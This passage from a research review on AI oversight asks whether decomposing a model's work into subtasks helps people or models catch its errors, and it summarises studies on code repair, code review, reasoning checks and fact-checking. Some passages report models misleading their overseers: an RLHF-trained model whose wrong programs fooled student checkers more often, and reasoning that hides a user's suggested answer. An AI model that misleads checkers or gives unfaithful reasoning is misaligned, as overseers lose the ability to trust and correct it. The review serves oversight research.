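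*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of an improved version of the method. In this version, a Google Gemini model stated the overall aim before dividing a question, explained why each subtask mattered, and answered every subtask several times to check its confidence. The study had 3,957 questions and 416 participants, and three participants answered each question in each condition.

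With subtasks, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone. The overall figure rose only because people agreed with Gemini more often when it was right. An overseer mainly needs help with the questions that the model gets wrong, so the overall gain doesn't make up for this loss. On questions about whether an AI agent's plan was safe, people recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans when working alone and 84.9% when they had subtasks.

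The participants may have had too little left to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtask answers, and in most sessions all of them, so people spent their time reviewing its answers instead of working out their own. In the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, participants had to answer the subtasks the model was unsure of, and their accuracy on questions the model got wrong hardly changed (19.3% alone and 20.5% with subtasks). However, the two studies used different models and questions, and Shi and colleagues warn that their own comparisons do not establish what caused the differences.

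### Following an agent's steps

People who use AI agents face a practical version of this problem, because an agent may take dozens of steps on a task and report them all. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, the display listed every action along with summaries. Participants could inspect the steps and intervene, but 10 of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when there were only two.

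In the second study, participants found the fewest errors when they had a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most when they had a summary of the task's specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable. Yet they felt lost when the display showed too little of the process.

The third study tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, it suggests that speed and confidence are not reliable signs that people are checking well.

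### Coupling, low cohesion or something else?

Context dependence explains the errors in which a dance became a proposal and adults became high-school students. A careful person who saw only the same piece of text could have made the same mistakes. Context dependence also explains much of the indirect evidence in the film reviews and the details lost from the novels. To prevent these errors, the checkers needed to see more context with each piece, or the work had to be divided differently, because checking each piece more carefully would not have helped.

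The drop in accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong looks more like shared error. The checkers' errors depended on the model's, because people who review a model's answers tend to adopt its mistakes. None of these experiments measured sensitivity, the third form of coupling.

Low cohesion probably explains more of the false positives in the claim trees than context dependence does. For the claim about the film banned in China, judges had to confirm that the reviewer was glad, that the reason was the political statement, and that it had spread around the world. They confirmed some of these and didn't notice that one was missing. Of the eight trees in which judges overlooked missing evidence, seven also had steps that were too complicated. But low cohesion is hard to separate from context dependence here, because all three trees with ambiguous quotations also had complicated steps. Turns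 in the programming relay had low cohesion too, since each person had ten minutes to read the notes, understand the puzzle, look for mistakes and write code.

Other failures had little to do with either of the software designers' criteria. Some of Ought's experts wrote bad arguments, and some people who received science questions didn't know enough science. The gardening subtasks would even score well on both criteria, because each had a single purpose and someone could have answered it without seeing the others. But they were useless to an overseer because they left out the question she wanted answered.

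## Do measures of software design predict which decomposition helps the checker?

A computer can calculate many measures of software design without understanding what the code is for. If one of these measures predicted which decomposition helps a checker most, an overseer could choose between two decompositions before she understood either. The most direct test so far is *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), in which people repaired faulty programs written by GPT-4, a leading model at the time. The study compared several ways of dividing those programs.

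### Repairing programs that GPT-4 got wrong

The programs were attempts at contest problems, which are short, difficult puzzles with hidden tests. Wen and colleagues picked 30 problems on which GPT-4's program failed at least one test. They recruited 30 Python programmers, who spent 177 hours on the study. Eleven were experts, six of whom had won medals at national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve problems of medium difficulty but hardly any difficult ones.

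GPT-4 divided each program into named functions and described what each function did. The researchers kept a division only if the program still gave the same outputs on the tests, so dividing it did not add or remove any faults that the tests could detect. They had GPT-4 divide finished programs rather than write them in pieces from the start, partly because it did slightly worse when writing in pieces, solving 16.7% of one set of problems instead of 18.3%.

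To compare decompositions, Wen and colleagues defined "assistive value", the quality of the program added up over the time someone spends repairing it:

η = ∫₀ᵀ *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *q*(*t*) is the share of tests the program passes after *t* minutes of repair, and *T* is the total time. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at first, and the programmer has an hour. If she fixes the fault after 50 minutes, the assistive value is 0.4 × 50 + 1 × 10 = 30. If a better decomposition lets her fix it after 20 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48.

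Programmers repaired different decompositions of the same program and wrote down what helped or hindered them. The researchers chose five pairs from these records, each with a better decomposition, a worse one and the comments on them. GPT-4 then used these examples to criticise its first decomposition of a new program, revise it, and pick the version it predicted would help most.

| | Fully repaired, program not divided | Fully repaired, learned decomposition |
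|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The learned decompositions also cut the time non-experts needed to reach an average test pass rate of 68% from 40 minutes to 12. With this help, non-experts did about as well as experts without it. The decompositions helped mainly on harder problems and made little difference on those that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes anyway.

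These results are much better than those of Xu et al. and Shi et al., whose participants gained little or nothing from subtasks on the questions the model got wrong. One likely reason is that programmers can run code and test one function at a time. They could also see the whole program and the original problem throughout, so the experiment shows that a good division helps someone who can see everything. That is easier than working in isolation, as factored cognition requires.

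### A measure of branching

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a standard measure of code complexity could have predicted which decompositions helped. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of places where a function can branch, plus one. A function that adds one surcharge if a parcel weighs over 20 kg and another if the address is on an island has a complexity of 3. Programmers often take a high number as a warning that code will be hard to understand and test.

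One decomposition in the study lowered this measure mechanically by moving every branch and loop into its own function. For example, a program with one function containing five separate branches has a complexity of 6. After the move, it has five functions with a complexity of 2 each and a main function with a complexity of 1, so the average drops to 1.8. But the program still makes the same five decisions, and a reader now has six functions to read.

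The researchers measured all the decompositions on two sets of contest problems. The figures for one set were:

| Version of the program | Functions per program | Average complexity | Average complexity of each program's most complex part |
|---|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4 first wrote it | 0.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Divided at every branch and loop | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4's first decomposition | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
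| Learned decomposition | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

The mechanical division had the lowest complexity, but it did not help people effectively. The learned decompositions were slightly less complex than GPT-4's first attempts, so lower complexity can go with a more helpful decomposition, but the measure doesn't show when to stop reducing it.

A more direct test used pairs of decompositions whose assistive value was already known. The less complex decomposition was the more helpful one 48.4% of the time, no better than chance. Programmers who compared the two without repairing either were right 49.5% of the time, even with a majority vote among three of them. GPT-4 was right 66.7% of the time without examples, which the programmers also lacked, and 78.1% with examples from people's repairs. An overseer's first impression of which decomposition will be easier to check is probably unreliable.

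### What the measure leaves out

Cyclomatic complexity measures branching within a function, not coupling or cohesion. For example, Stevens and colleagues describe a module that alternately returns zero and one. A programmer can write it without branches by subtracting the last value from one each time. Its complexity is then 1, the lowest possible, but its results are as unpredictable as those of a version with branches.

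The mechanical division may well have scored badly on coupling and cohesion, the criteria used by Stevens and colleagues. A function that contains only the inside of a loop needs most of the loop's variables and seldom does a complete job. But Wen and colleagues did not measure coupling or cohesion, so their result does not show whether these older criteria would have predicted the helpful decompositions any better.

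The participants' comments suggest that cohesion, at least, was important. One participant recommended dividing programs at "logical breakpoints, but not syntax". The comment was about a puzzle in which two pirates take turns removing coins from numbered chests. The program has to print the fewest moves that will empty the chests, or −1 if they can't be emptied. It printed −1 if there was only one chest or an even number of chests. The less helpful decomposition tested for an even number in one function and for a single chest in another, which Daniel Jackson calls fragmentation. The more helpful decomposition had one function for the question "Can the game be finished?"

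The same comment also recommended separate steps for reading the input, checking whether the game can finish, calculating the answer and printing it. This is very close to the division by processing stages that Parnas criticised. But Parnas wanted programs that were easy to change later, while these programmers only had to follow one short program well enough to find its fault. If work only needs to be checked once, it may be reasonable to divide it by the order of its steps.

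Dividing a program also helped people notice what was missing. In one puzzle about piles, the learned decomposition gave each of two special cases its own function, and people quickly realised that a third case was missing. Neither function was wrong, so someone who checked them separately would have approved both.

### The puzzle about doors

Another of the learned decompositions exposed a false assumption in a program meant to solve a puzzle about opening and closing doors. GPT-4 divided the program into a function called "toggle doors" and a smaller one called "toggle single door", which made it obvious that the program dealt with each door independently. In the puzzle the doors affected each other, so people could find the fault directly.

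This decomposition looks excellent by the software designers' criteria, because the smaller function has one purpose and the code for one door needs no information about the others. But the coupling is low because the solution mistakenly ignores connections that exist in the problem. Measures of coupling describe only the connections in the solution, so an overseer who used them to compare two programs for this puzzle might well prefer the wrong one.

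The clean division was still useful because it made the assumption easy to see for anyone who also knew the puzzle. Someone who received only "toggle single door" would confirm that it toggles a door. In factored cognition, the fault would therefore be visible mainly to whoever judges the decomposition, because they see both the original question and the list of subtasks.

### A weaker model checks a stronger one

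Wen and colleagues also had models judge whether GPT-4's programs were correct. On one set of problems, GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, was 6.1% accurate with the original programs and 22.4% accurate with the learned decompositions. GPT-4 was only 10.2% accurate when judging its own original programs, so the weaker model did better with the decompositions than the stronger one did without them.

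These numbers are strangely low for a yes-or-no question. Guessing at random would be right about half the time, and approving everything would have been right 18.3% of the time, the share of GPT-4's programs that were correct. The accuracy is therefore probably the share of faulty programs that the checker recognised as faulty. The numbers fit this reading, since 98 of the 120 programs were wrong, and 6 and 22 out of 98 are 6.1% and 22.4%.

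On this reading, the figures don't measure how many correct programs the checker rejected, so a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. The decompositions may have helped GPT-3.5 find faults, but they may also have made it more likely to reject programs in general. GPT-4's attempts to repair its own programs give some reason for caution. With the learned decompositions, its accuracy in judging them rose from 10.2% to 42.9%, but only 21.7% of the programs were fully correct after repair, compared with 18.3% without decomposition.

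The mechanical division, which barely helped people, raised GPT-4's accuracy in judging its own programs from 10.2% to 30.0%. GPT-4's first decomposition raised it only slightly more, to 32.7%. A decomposition that barely helps a human checker may still help a model, so developers who want both to check the same work might need to test it on each.

### Faults that people tend to overlook

Wen and colleagues did not test their method on programs with the kind of subtle errors people overlook. This is a serious gap, because those are the errors Bowkis and colleagues expect to remain after training on human approval.

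A separate experiment shows how that can happen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed that people checking programs mostly write two or three simple tests. They then rewarded a small model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after the training, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. Their judgements were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%.

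After the training, the model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. Nothing in the reward concerned structure, so a model can apparently become harder to check without anyone intending it. Complexity and human error rose together in this experiment, which is some evidence that complexity predicts how hard a program is to check. But the wrong programs had also become better at passing simple tests, and that alone could have misled the students.

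### Do coupling and cohesion predict faults?

Software researchers have tested measures of coupling and cohesion, usually by checking whether they predict which parts of a program contain faults. In an early study, *A Validation of Object-Oriented Design Metrics as Quality Indicators* (Basili, Briand and Melo, 1995), eight teams of students each wrote a system for a video rental shop. Independent professional testers found faults in 58 of the systems' 180 classes, or modules.

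Basili and colleagues measured a class's coupling by counting the other classes whose functions or variables it uses. Classes with higher coupling were clearly more likely to be faulty, but coupling alone accounted for only about 7% of the uncertainty over which classes had faults. They then combined it with four other facts about each class, including how many functions it calls and whether it reused older code. The combined model singled out 80 of the 180 classes, which contained 250 of the 268 faults. But they had fitted the model to the same 180 classes, so it would probably do less well on a new program.

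Basili and colleagues' measure of cohesion predicted nothing, but this may be because of how the measure is defined. It counts the pairs of functions in a class that have no variable in common and subtracts the pairs that do. A higher score means less cohesion, and any negative score becomes zero. A class with four functions has six pairs, and it scores zero whether all six share a variable (0 − 6, which becomes zero) or only three do (3 − 3). At least half of the classes in the study scored zero, and Basili and colleagues say that the definition kept them from analysing the real effect of cohesion.

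#### Is it only size?

Larger classes tend to use more other classes, which is called coupling, and they also have more lines that could contain a mistake. In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) gave an invented example of how size could make coupling appear to cause mistakes when it doesn't.

| | Highly coupled classes that are faulty | Other classes that are faulty |
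|---|---|---|
| Large classes | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Small classes | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |
| All classes | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |

Coupling makes no difference among large classes or among small ones. But most highly coupled classes are large, so anyone who looked only at the bottom row would think coupling caused most of the faults.

They then examined 174 real classes from a telecommunications program, 70 of which had caused failures for users. A class one standard deviation above another in coupling had 39% higher odds of being faulty when they ignored size. The difference fell to 2%, which chance could easily explain, once they accounted for the number of lines. The measure of cohesion that Basili and colleagues had used was also no longer associated with faults, but size remained a good predictor of them.

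Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected to treating size as a confounding variable. A confounding variable has to come before the supposed cause, and programmers can measure many features of a design at least as early as its size. If a class is long *because* it has to deal with many others, adjusting for its length removes part of the harm that coupling does. The figures from the telecommunications program fit either explanation, since they show only that coupled classes are longer and that longer classes have more faults.

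In both cases, the length of a piece is probably as good a guide to where an overseer should spend her time as a simple count of dependencies, and it is easy to measure. El Emam and colleagues drew a similar conclusion for managers who want an early warning of faulty code.

These studies also look at where the faults are, but the overseer needs to know whether someone who examines one part alone will notice them. The data include only faults that a tester or user has found. If high coupling makes faults harder to find, some highly coupled classes will appear sounder than they are.

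#### Errors between the parts

Faults between routines are closer to what worries an overseer. IfSQ's *Software Errors and Complexity*, a summary of a 1984 study by Basili and a co-author, reports that 39% of errors came from communication between routines. IfSQ, which publishes standards for program code, connects these errors with routines that use a value they receive without checking that it is present and within the expected range.

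A reader can find some of these errors by looking at one side, such as a routine that doesn't check what it receives, but has to compare both sides to find others, such as a weight sent in grams to a module that expects kilograms. If a similar share of the errors in an AI model's work fell between subtasks, checking every answer carefully could still miss more than a third of them. Tony Hoare's rule of composition suggests assigning someone to compare what each piece delivers with what the next one needs.

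### Splitting a change before someone reviews it

Programmers usually review changes to a program rather than the whole program, and a single change often mixes several purposes, such as a repair, a new feature and some tidying up. In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) examined 453 changes from four open-source projects and found that 17% mixed purposes in this way. Splitting such a change makes what the reviewer sees more cohesive without altering the code.

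Tao and Kim wrote a tool that does this automatically. It puts formatting changes in one group, then groups lines that depend on each other and lines that changed in similar ways. The last rule covers cases such as one where a programmer had added the same protection against corrupted data to five independent functions. The tool divided 69% of the mixed changes exactly as people did. In one failure, it separated two new functions for the same mathematical feature because they did not refer to each other and their names were not similar enough.

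Eighteen students then answered questions about 12 mixed changes, such as what a change was for and whether it contained a mistake. They saw half of the changes arranged by file, as reviewers usually do, and half arranged by purpose. They scored 7.94 on average with the arrangement by file and 9.40 with the arrangement by purpose. The arrangement by purpose, which was unfamiliar to them, did not save time and if anything took slightly longer. Tao and Kim used only changes that their tool had divided well. They left the effects of dividing too finely to future work, so their result does not show that more division is always better.

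The tool can also make a small mistake easy to notice. In one of the changes, a programmer renamed a value but forgot to update the line that used it. The program passed its tests, and the programmer found the mistake only afterwards. The tool had put those few lines in their own group, separate from everything mentioned in the programmer's description of the change.

A later experiment tested more directly whether reviewers find faults. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues asked 28 professional developers and students to review about 100 lines of changes to a simple arcade game. The changes gave one enemy new behaviour and reorganised some older code, and the researchers had planted three defects in them. Half of the participants received everything as one change, and the other half received it as two separate changes.

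| | One mixed change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and it is based on seven comments. Both groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on the number of defects found, but it gives no sign that separating the changes helped people find more.

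Screen recordings suggest why there were fewer false alarms. People who received separate changes opened other files more often to see how the rest of the program used the code. One reviewer of the mixed change complained that only one class used a certain function, when several others used it too. Checking the other files would have prevented this error. So the cohesive pieces seem to have worked partly by encouraging people to look outside them. Di Biase and colleagues let everyone read the whole program, but a checker in a strict version of factored cognition has no other files to open.

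Reviewers also tend to like such tools. In *Decomposing composite changes for code review and regression test* (2019), engineers at PayPal tried another tool for splitting mixed changes and found that it helped them understand and validate the changes. Their opinion deserves more weight than that of the programmers who compared decompositions without repairing anything, because the engineers had used the tool, but it is weaker evidence than a count of the faults they found or missed.

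### Reviewing changes that AI wrote

In most of these experiments, people had plenty of time to review human-written code. Reviewers of AI-written code may have less attention to give. Bodkin and colleagues analysed proposed changes to more than 2,000 open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of the changes showed traces of AI authorship. As signs of automation increased, a smaller share of changes got a formal review from someone other than the author, and reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines.

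Changes with traces of AI authorship were less likely to be reviewed than other changes, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor. Reviewers may be reacting to how much some contributors submit rather than to AI authorship. The share of changes reviewed fell below 30% for contributors they call "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once. A better decomposition cannot help with a change that nobody reads, although people might read more changes if the pieces were smaller and clearer.

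AI reviewers may save people less work than they hope. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), earlier research found that they can reduce manual effort but may also produce more comments without making reviews any quicker. AI reviewers can also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collects many AI reviews of AI-written changes, but its records don't include which models were involved or which changes really had defects, so they can't be used to measure this problem. The paper proposes planting known faults in realistic changes and comparing reviewers that use the same model that wrote the change, a related model and an independent one.

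Experiments on people are missing too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed reviewers of AI-written changes, calls for controlled studies of how such changes affect reviewers' fatigue, confidence and tendency to trust the machine. It also raises the question of which supporting evidence, such as test logs or a record of the reasons for a change, improves a review. The same studies could answer many of the questions that the contest programs left open. Researchers would need to give reviewers one AI-written change divided in several ways, with different levels of coupling and cohesion but about the same length, and plant some faults that look right at first glance.

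## Does isolating the steps of a model's reasoning help another model check them?

A model sees only what is in its input, whereas a person reviewing one small change can open other files. Researchers can therefore show a model the same reasoning step with and without the surrounding steps and compare how often it notices a mistake. Most of these experiments use mathematics or fact-checking, where people can establish the right verdict.

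### Checking each step against its premises

In 2023, leading models were poor at checking long solutions. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on complete solutions to mathematical and other short problems, half of which contained a mistake, and asked whether the reasoning was correct. ChatGPT approved 97% of the sound solutions but also 93% of the flawed ones, for an average accuracy of 52%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

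The researchers suspected that irrelevant material was distracting ChatGPT. They had it write solutions in a new format that numbers the facts in the question and then gives, for each step, the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it uses. For each check, ChatGPT received one step, the statements that step cited and a worked example of a check, but not the rest of the solution. A solution passed only if every step did. ChatGPT now approved 85% of the sound solutions but recognised only 54% of the flawed ones. The average of 69% was a clear improvement.

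The format can also reveal when a step relies on a fact it doesn't cite. In one problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. ChatGPT correctly subtracted to get 0.46 inches for April, but cited only the statement about April. The checker rejected this step because that statement alone isn't enough to calculate 0.46. Filtering out such solutions slightly reduced the share of right final answers, because some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

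Misreadings were harder to catch. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has. ChatGPT converted the quarters into cents and concluded that she started with 267 pennies. The arithmetic was right, and the checker missed the mistake.

On a task that asks a model to join the last letters of several words, accuracy was 51% with or without isolation. Ling and colleagues think isolation did not help because each step depends on all the earlier ones, which leaves nothing irrelevant to remove. Repeating the checks also caught few additional errors, presumably because the model repeated its mistakes. On one set of problems, taking ten votes on each step instead of one raised the share of sound solutions approved from 86% to 92%, but the share of flawed ones caught only from 38% to 40%.

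### A solution as a graph of premises

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to solutions in the usual format. It defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. A model finds each step's premises, which turns the list of steps into a graph.

Suppose a school takes 84 pupils and 6 teachers to a museum. A coach holds 30 people and costs £200. Pupils pay £4 each to enter, and teachers go free. A model works out the total cost but makes a mistake in the second step.

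| Step | What the model writes | Earlier steps it uses | Does it follow from them? | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 + 6 = 90 people | None | Yes | Correct |
| 2 | 90 ÷ 30 = 4 coaches | 1 | No | Error |
| 3 | 4 × £200 = £800 for coaches | 2 | Yes | Accumulation error |
| 4 | 84 × £4 = £336 for tickets | None | Yes | Correct |
| 5 | £800 + £336 = £1,136 in total | 3 and 4 | Yes | Accumulation error |

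Someone checking step 5 needs only the numbers from steps 3 and 4. Step 5 follows from those numbers, but the one from step 3 is wrong, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an accumulation error. Nobody has to judge these errors separately, because once a checker has marked step 2 as wrong, a program can follow the links and mark steps 3 and 5. The program leaves step 4 unmarked because it does not depend on step 2. The correct total is £936.

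A missing premise can hide a mistake. Suppose the model had instead written 90 × £4 = £360 for the tickets, citing the number of people and the price but not the fact that teachers go free. A checker who saw only the cited facts would approve the step. An unnecessary premise does less harm, so Mukherjee and colleagues cared most about what share of the premises a step depends on a model finds. The larger models they tried found about 90% or more of them. Asking for all of a step's premises at once worked better than asking about each earlier step in turn, which led models to include steps that mattered only indirectly.

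In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote solutions to four sets of mathematical problems, and seven models checked them. With full context, a checker saw the question and every step so far. With the graph, it checked the step alone for arithmetic mistakes and the step together with its premises for logical mistakes, and a program then labelled the accumulation errors. The graph raised GPT-4o's average accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the set. The figures below are for solutions to primary-school problems that ended in a wrong answer.

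| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, full context | Llama 3.1 70B, premises | GPT-4o, full context | GPT-4o, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| Error | 61% | 75% | 48% | 55% |
| Accumulation error | 12% | 58% | 13% | 45% |

The gains were by far the largest for accumulation errors, which the program labels automatically. Gains on errors the checker has to find itself were smaller (14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o), and both models also rejected more correct steps. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest checker on this measure, rejected far too many correct solutions. On competition problems, its accuracy on correct solutions fell from 91% to 51%, and its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 55%.

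Mukherjee and colleagues also had GPT-4o plant mistakes in correct solutions. With full context, GPT-4o labelled 75% of the steps in these solutions correctly, compared with 54% in solutions with naturally occurring mistakes. Experiments that plant faults in AI-written code may therefore make reviewers look better than they are.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Checking a model's steps is worthwhile only if the steps led to the answer. A model can choose an answer for one reason and write a plausible argument for it afterwards. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

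Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether isolation makes reasoning more faithful. They had an early version of Claude answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it wrote out its steps and then answered. In a second method, it wrote subquestions and answered them in one continuous text. In a third, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context without seeing the original question. It could copy earlier answers into later subquestions, and a final call combined the subquestions and answers. This is close to Ought's system of workspaces, with a model in every role.

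| | Step by step | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when the reasoning contained a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

If a planted mistake in the reasoning rarely changes the answer, the answer probably did not depend much on the reasoning. By this measure, writing subquestions helped even when the model answered them all in one context. In the last test, the user's message proposed a wrong answer. The model often adopted it, but its reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Writing subquestions gave no protection when the suggestion stayed in the context, but answering them in separate contexts worked much better. The final call still included the suggestion,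 which may explain the remaining fall of 9.2 points.

Accuracy fell for a related reason. A fresh context removes useful background along with the misleading suggestion. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without more context, got no answer, and asked again without fixing the problem. Factored decomposition was still more accurate than answering directly after seeing some examples (79.7%), so it kept part of the benefit of reasoning.

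An overseer might reasonably give up four points of accuracy for reasoning she can rely on more. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and nobody checked its reasoning for errors. Checking steps should be more useful when they are more faithful, but it won't necessarily be easier.

### Claims that can stand alone

Fact-checking programs have similar trouble with context. They often divide a text into short claims and look for evidence on each. Suppose a model's biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, wrongly credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A program that checks "Ann Jansson won a medal" without the rest of the biography may find a page about a different Ann Jansson and approve the claim.

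In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) propose two criteria for a good claim. It must mean the same by itself as it did in the original text (decontextuality), and it should add as little as possible to achieve this (minimality). More exactly, they prefer the wording that the most documents would support. For example, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify her. If the claim also includes her birthday and her club, an article that omits these details no longer fully supports it, and a checker may reject a claim whose main point is true.

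Decontextuality reduces context dependence by putting what the checker needs into the claim. Minimality resembles cohesion, because each extra detail is another thing to confirm. These two criteria conflict, because adding context to a claim makes it depend less on the surrounding text but also gives it less of a single purpose. Stevens and colleagues, by contrast, expected coupling and cohesion to improve together. Neither decontextuality nor minimality addresses sensitivity or shared error.

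Gunjal and Durrett tested several ways of wording 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. They counted a verdict as correct only if it agreed with a human's and relied on a document about the right person. People also rated 25 rewritten claims for minimality.

| Wording | Accuracy | Accuracy on unsupported claims | Average length | Rated minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short claim without added context | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 words | Not rated |
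| Context added after a simple instruction | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 words | 16% |
| Context added after a stricter instruction | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 words | 24% |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 words | 52% |

All three ways of adding context helped. The checker caught the most unsupported claims when given molecular facts, which keep the added context minimal, but it still missed about six in ten. Molecular facts were not the most accurate overall, so the evidence supports adding context more strongly than keeping it minimal.

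### When splitting a claim makes checking worse

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried to explain why studies had reached different results on whether splitting claims helps. They split each text into claims using one of several methods, retrieved evidence for each claim, had a model check it, and combined the scores. Splitting Wikipedia sentences into about four claims each raised the accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger checker, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%.

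They explain this with a simple comparison:

undivided: *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*)

divided: *A*(*k*ₚ) × (1 − *E*)

Here *A*(*k*) is a checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*, *k*ₒ is the complexity of the original text, and *k*ₚ is the complexity of an average piece. The error from retrieving evidence once is *e*. *E* includes the error from retrieving evidence for every piece and from mistakes in the splitting, so it is usually larger than *e*.

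Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. A weak checker that is 60% accurate on the whole text and 80% accurate on the pieces improves from 57% to 68%. A strong checker whose accuracy rises only from 85% to 90% falls from about 81% to 76.5%. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the errors separately, but the formula fits their results.

They also varied the length of the text and the number of pieces. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

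| Sentences in the text | Undivided | Best division | Nine pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 (undivided) | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 (three pieces) | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 (six pieces) | 0.62 |

Dividing nine sentences into nine pieces was no better than leaving them whole. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise reports that checkers do not perform best on the smallest claims, and proposes matching the size of the pieces to the checker. Claims can also be too large. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker sometimes approved a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

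#### Bad splits and missing evidence

Some of the harm comes from bad splits. One method turned a paragraph about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, into claims that included "One factor is its performance in combat situations." Someone who sees only this claim can't tell which aircraft it is about or what the factor affects. Other splits left out important details, repeated information or changed the meaning. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for such faults and revise the claims, the accuracy of one checker, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on a set of ChatGPT's answers. The checker's accuracy without splitting was 65.3%.

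Newer systems may split text more reliably. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of the 120 passages that people inspected. Most were minor, and correcting them hardly changed the scores. If *E* has fallen since 2024, splitting may now help in some cases where it used to hurt. But stronger checkers have less to gain. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, reported that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 but made checking two to four times as expensive.

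The checker also needs the right evidence for each piece. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) divided 399 social media claims about breaking news into 1,169 smaller ones. People marked the sentences in news reports that were relevant to each smaller claim. A model then read all the pieces and judged the original claim. Splitting helped significantly when each piece came with its own evidence. When all the evidence was repeated after every piece, splitting did not improve the results and often made them worse. A checker that left uncertain pieces unverified did less damage than one that gave confident but wrong verdicts.

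Even perfect claims and evidence cannot show what an answer has left out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared ways of judging an answer against a reference answer. When the verdict depended on completeness, dividing the answer into claims worked worse than judging it whole. On one such set of questions, dividing the *reference* and checking whether the answer covered each part was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than judging the answer whole. An overseer seldom has a reference answer to a question she can't answer herself, but she could list in advance what a good answer has to cover. Such a list might have helped in the study by Xu and colleagues, where none of the subtasks about gardening covered whether the tutor was suspicious.

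### Checking research mathematics with current models

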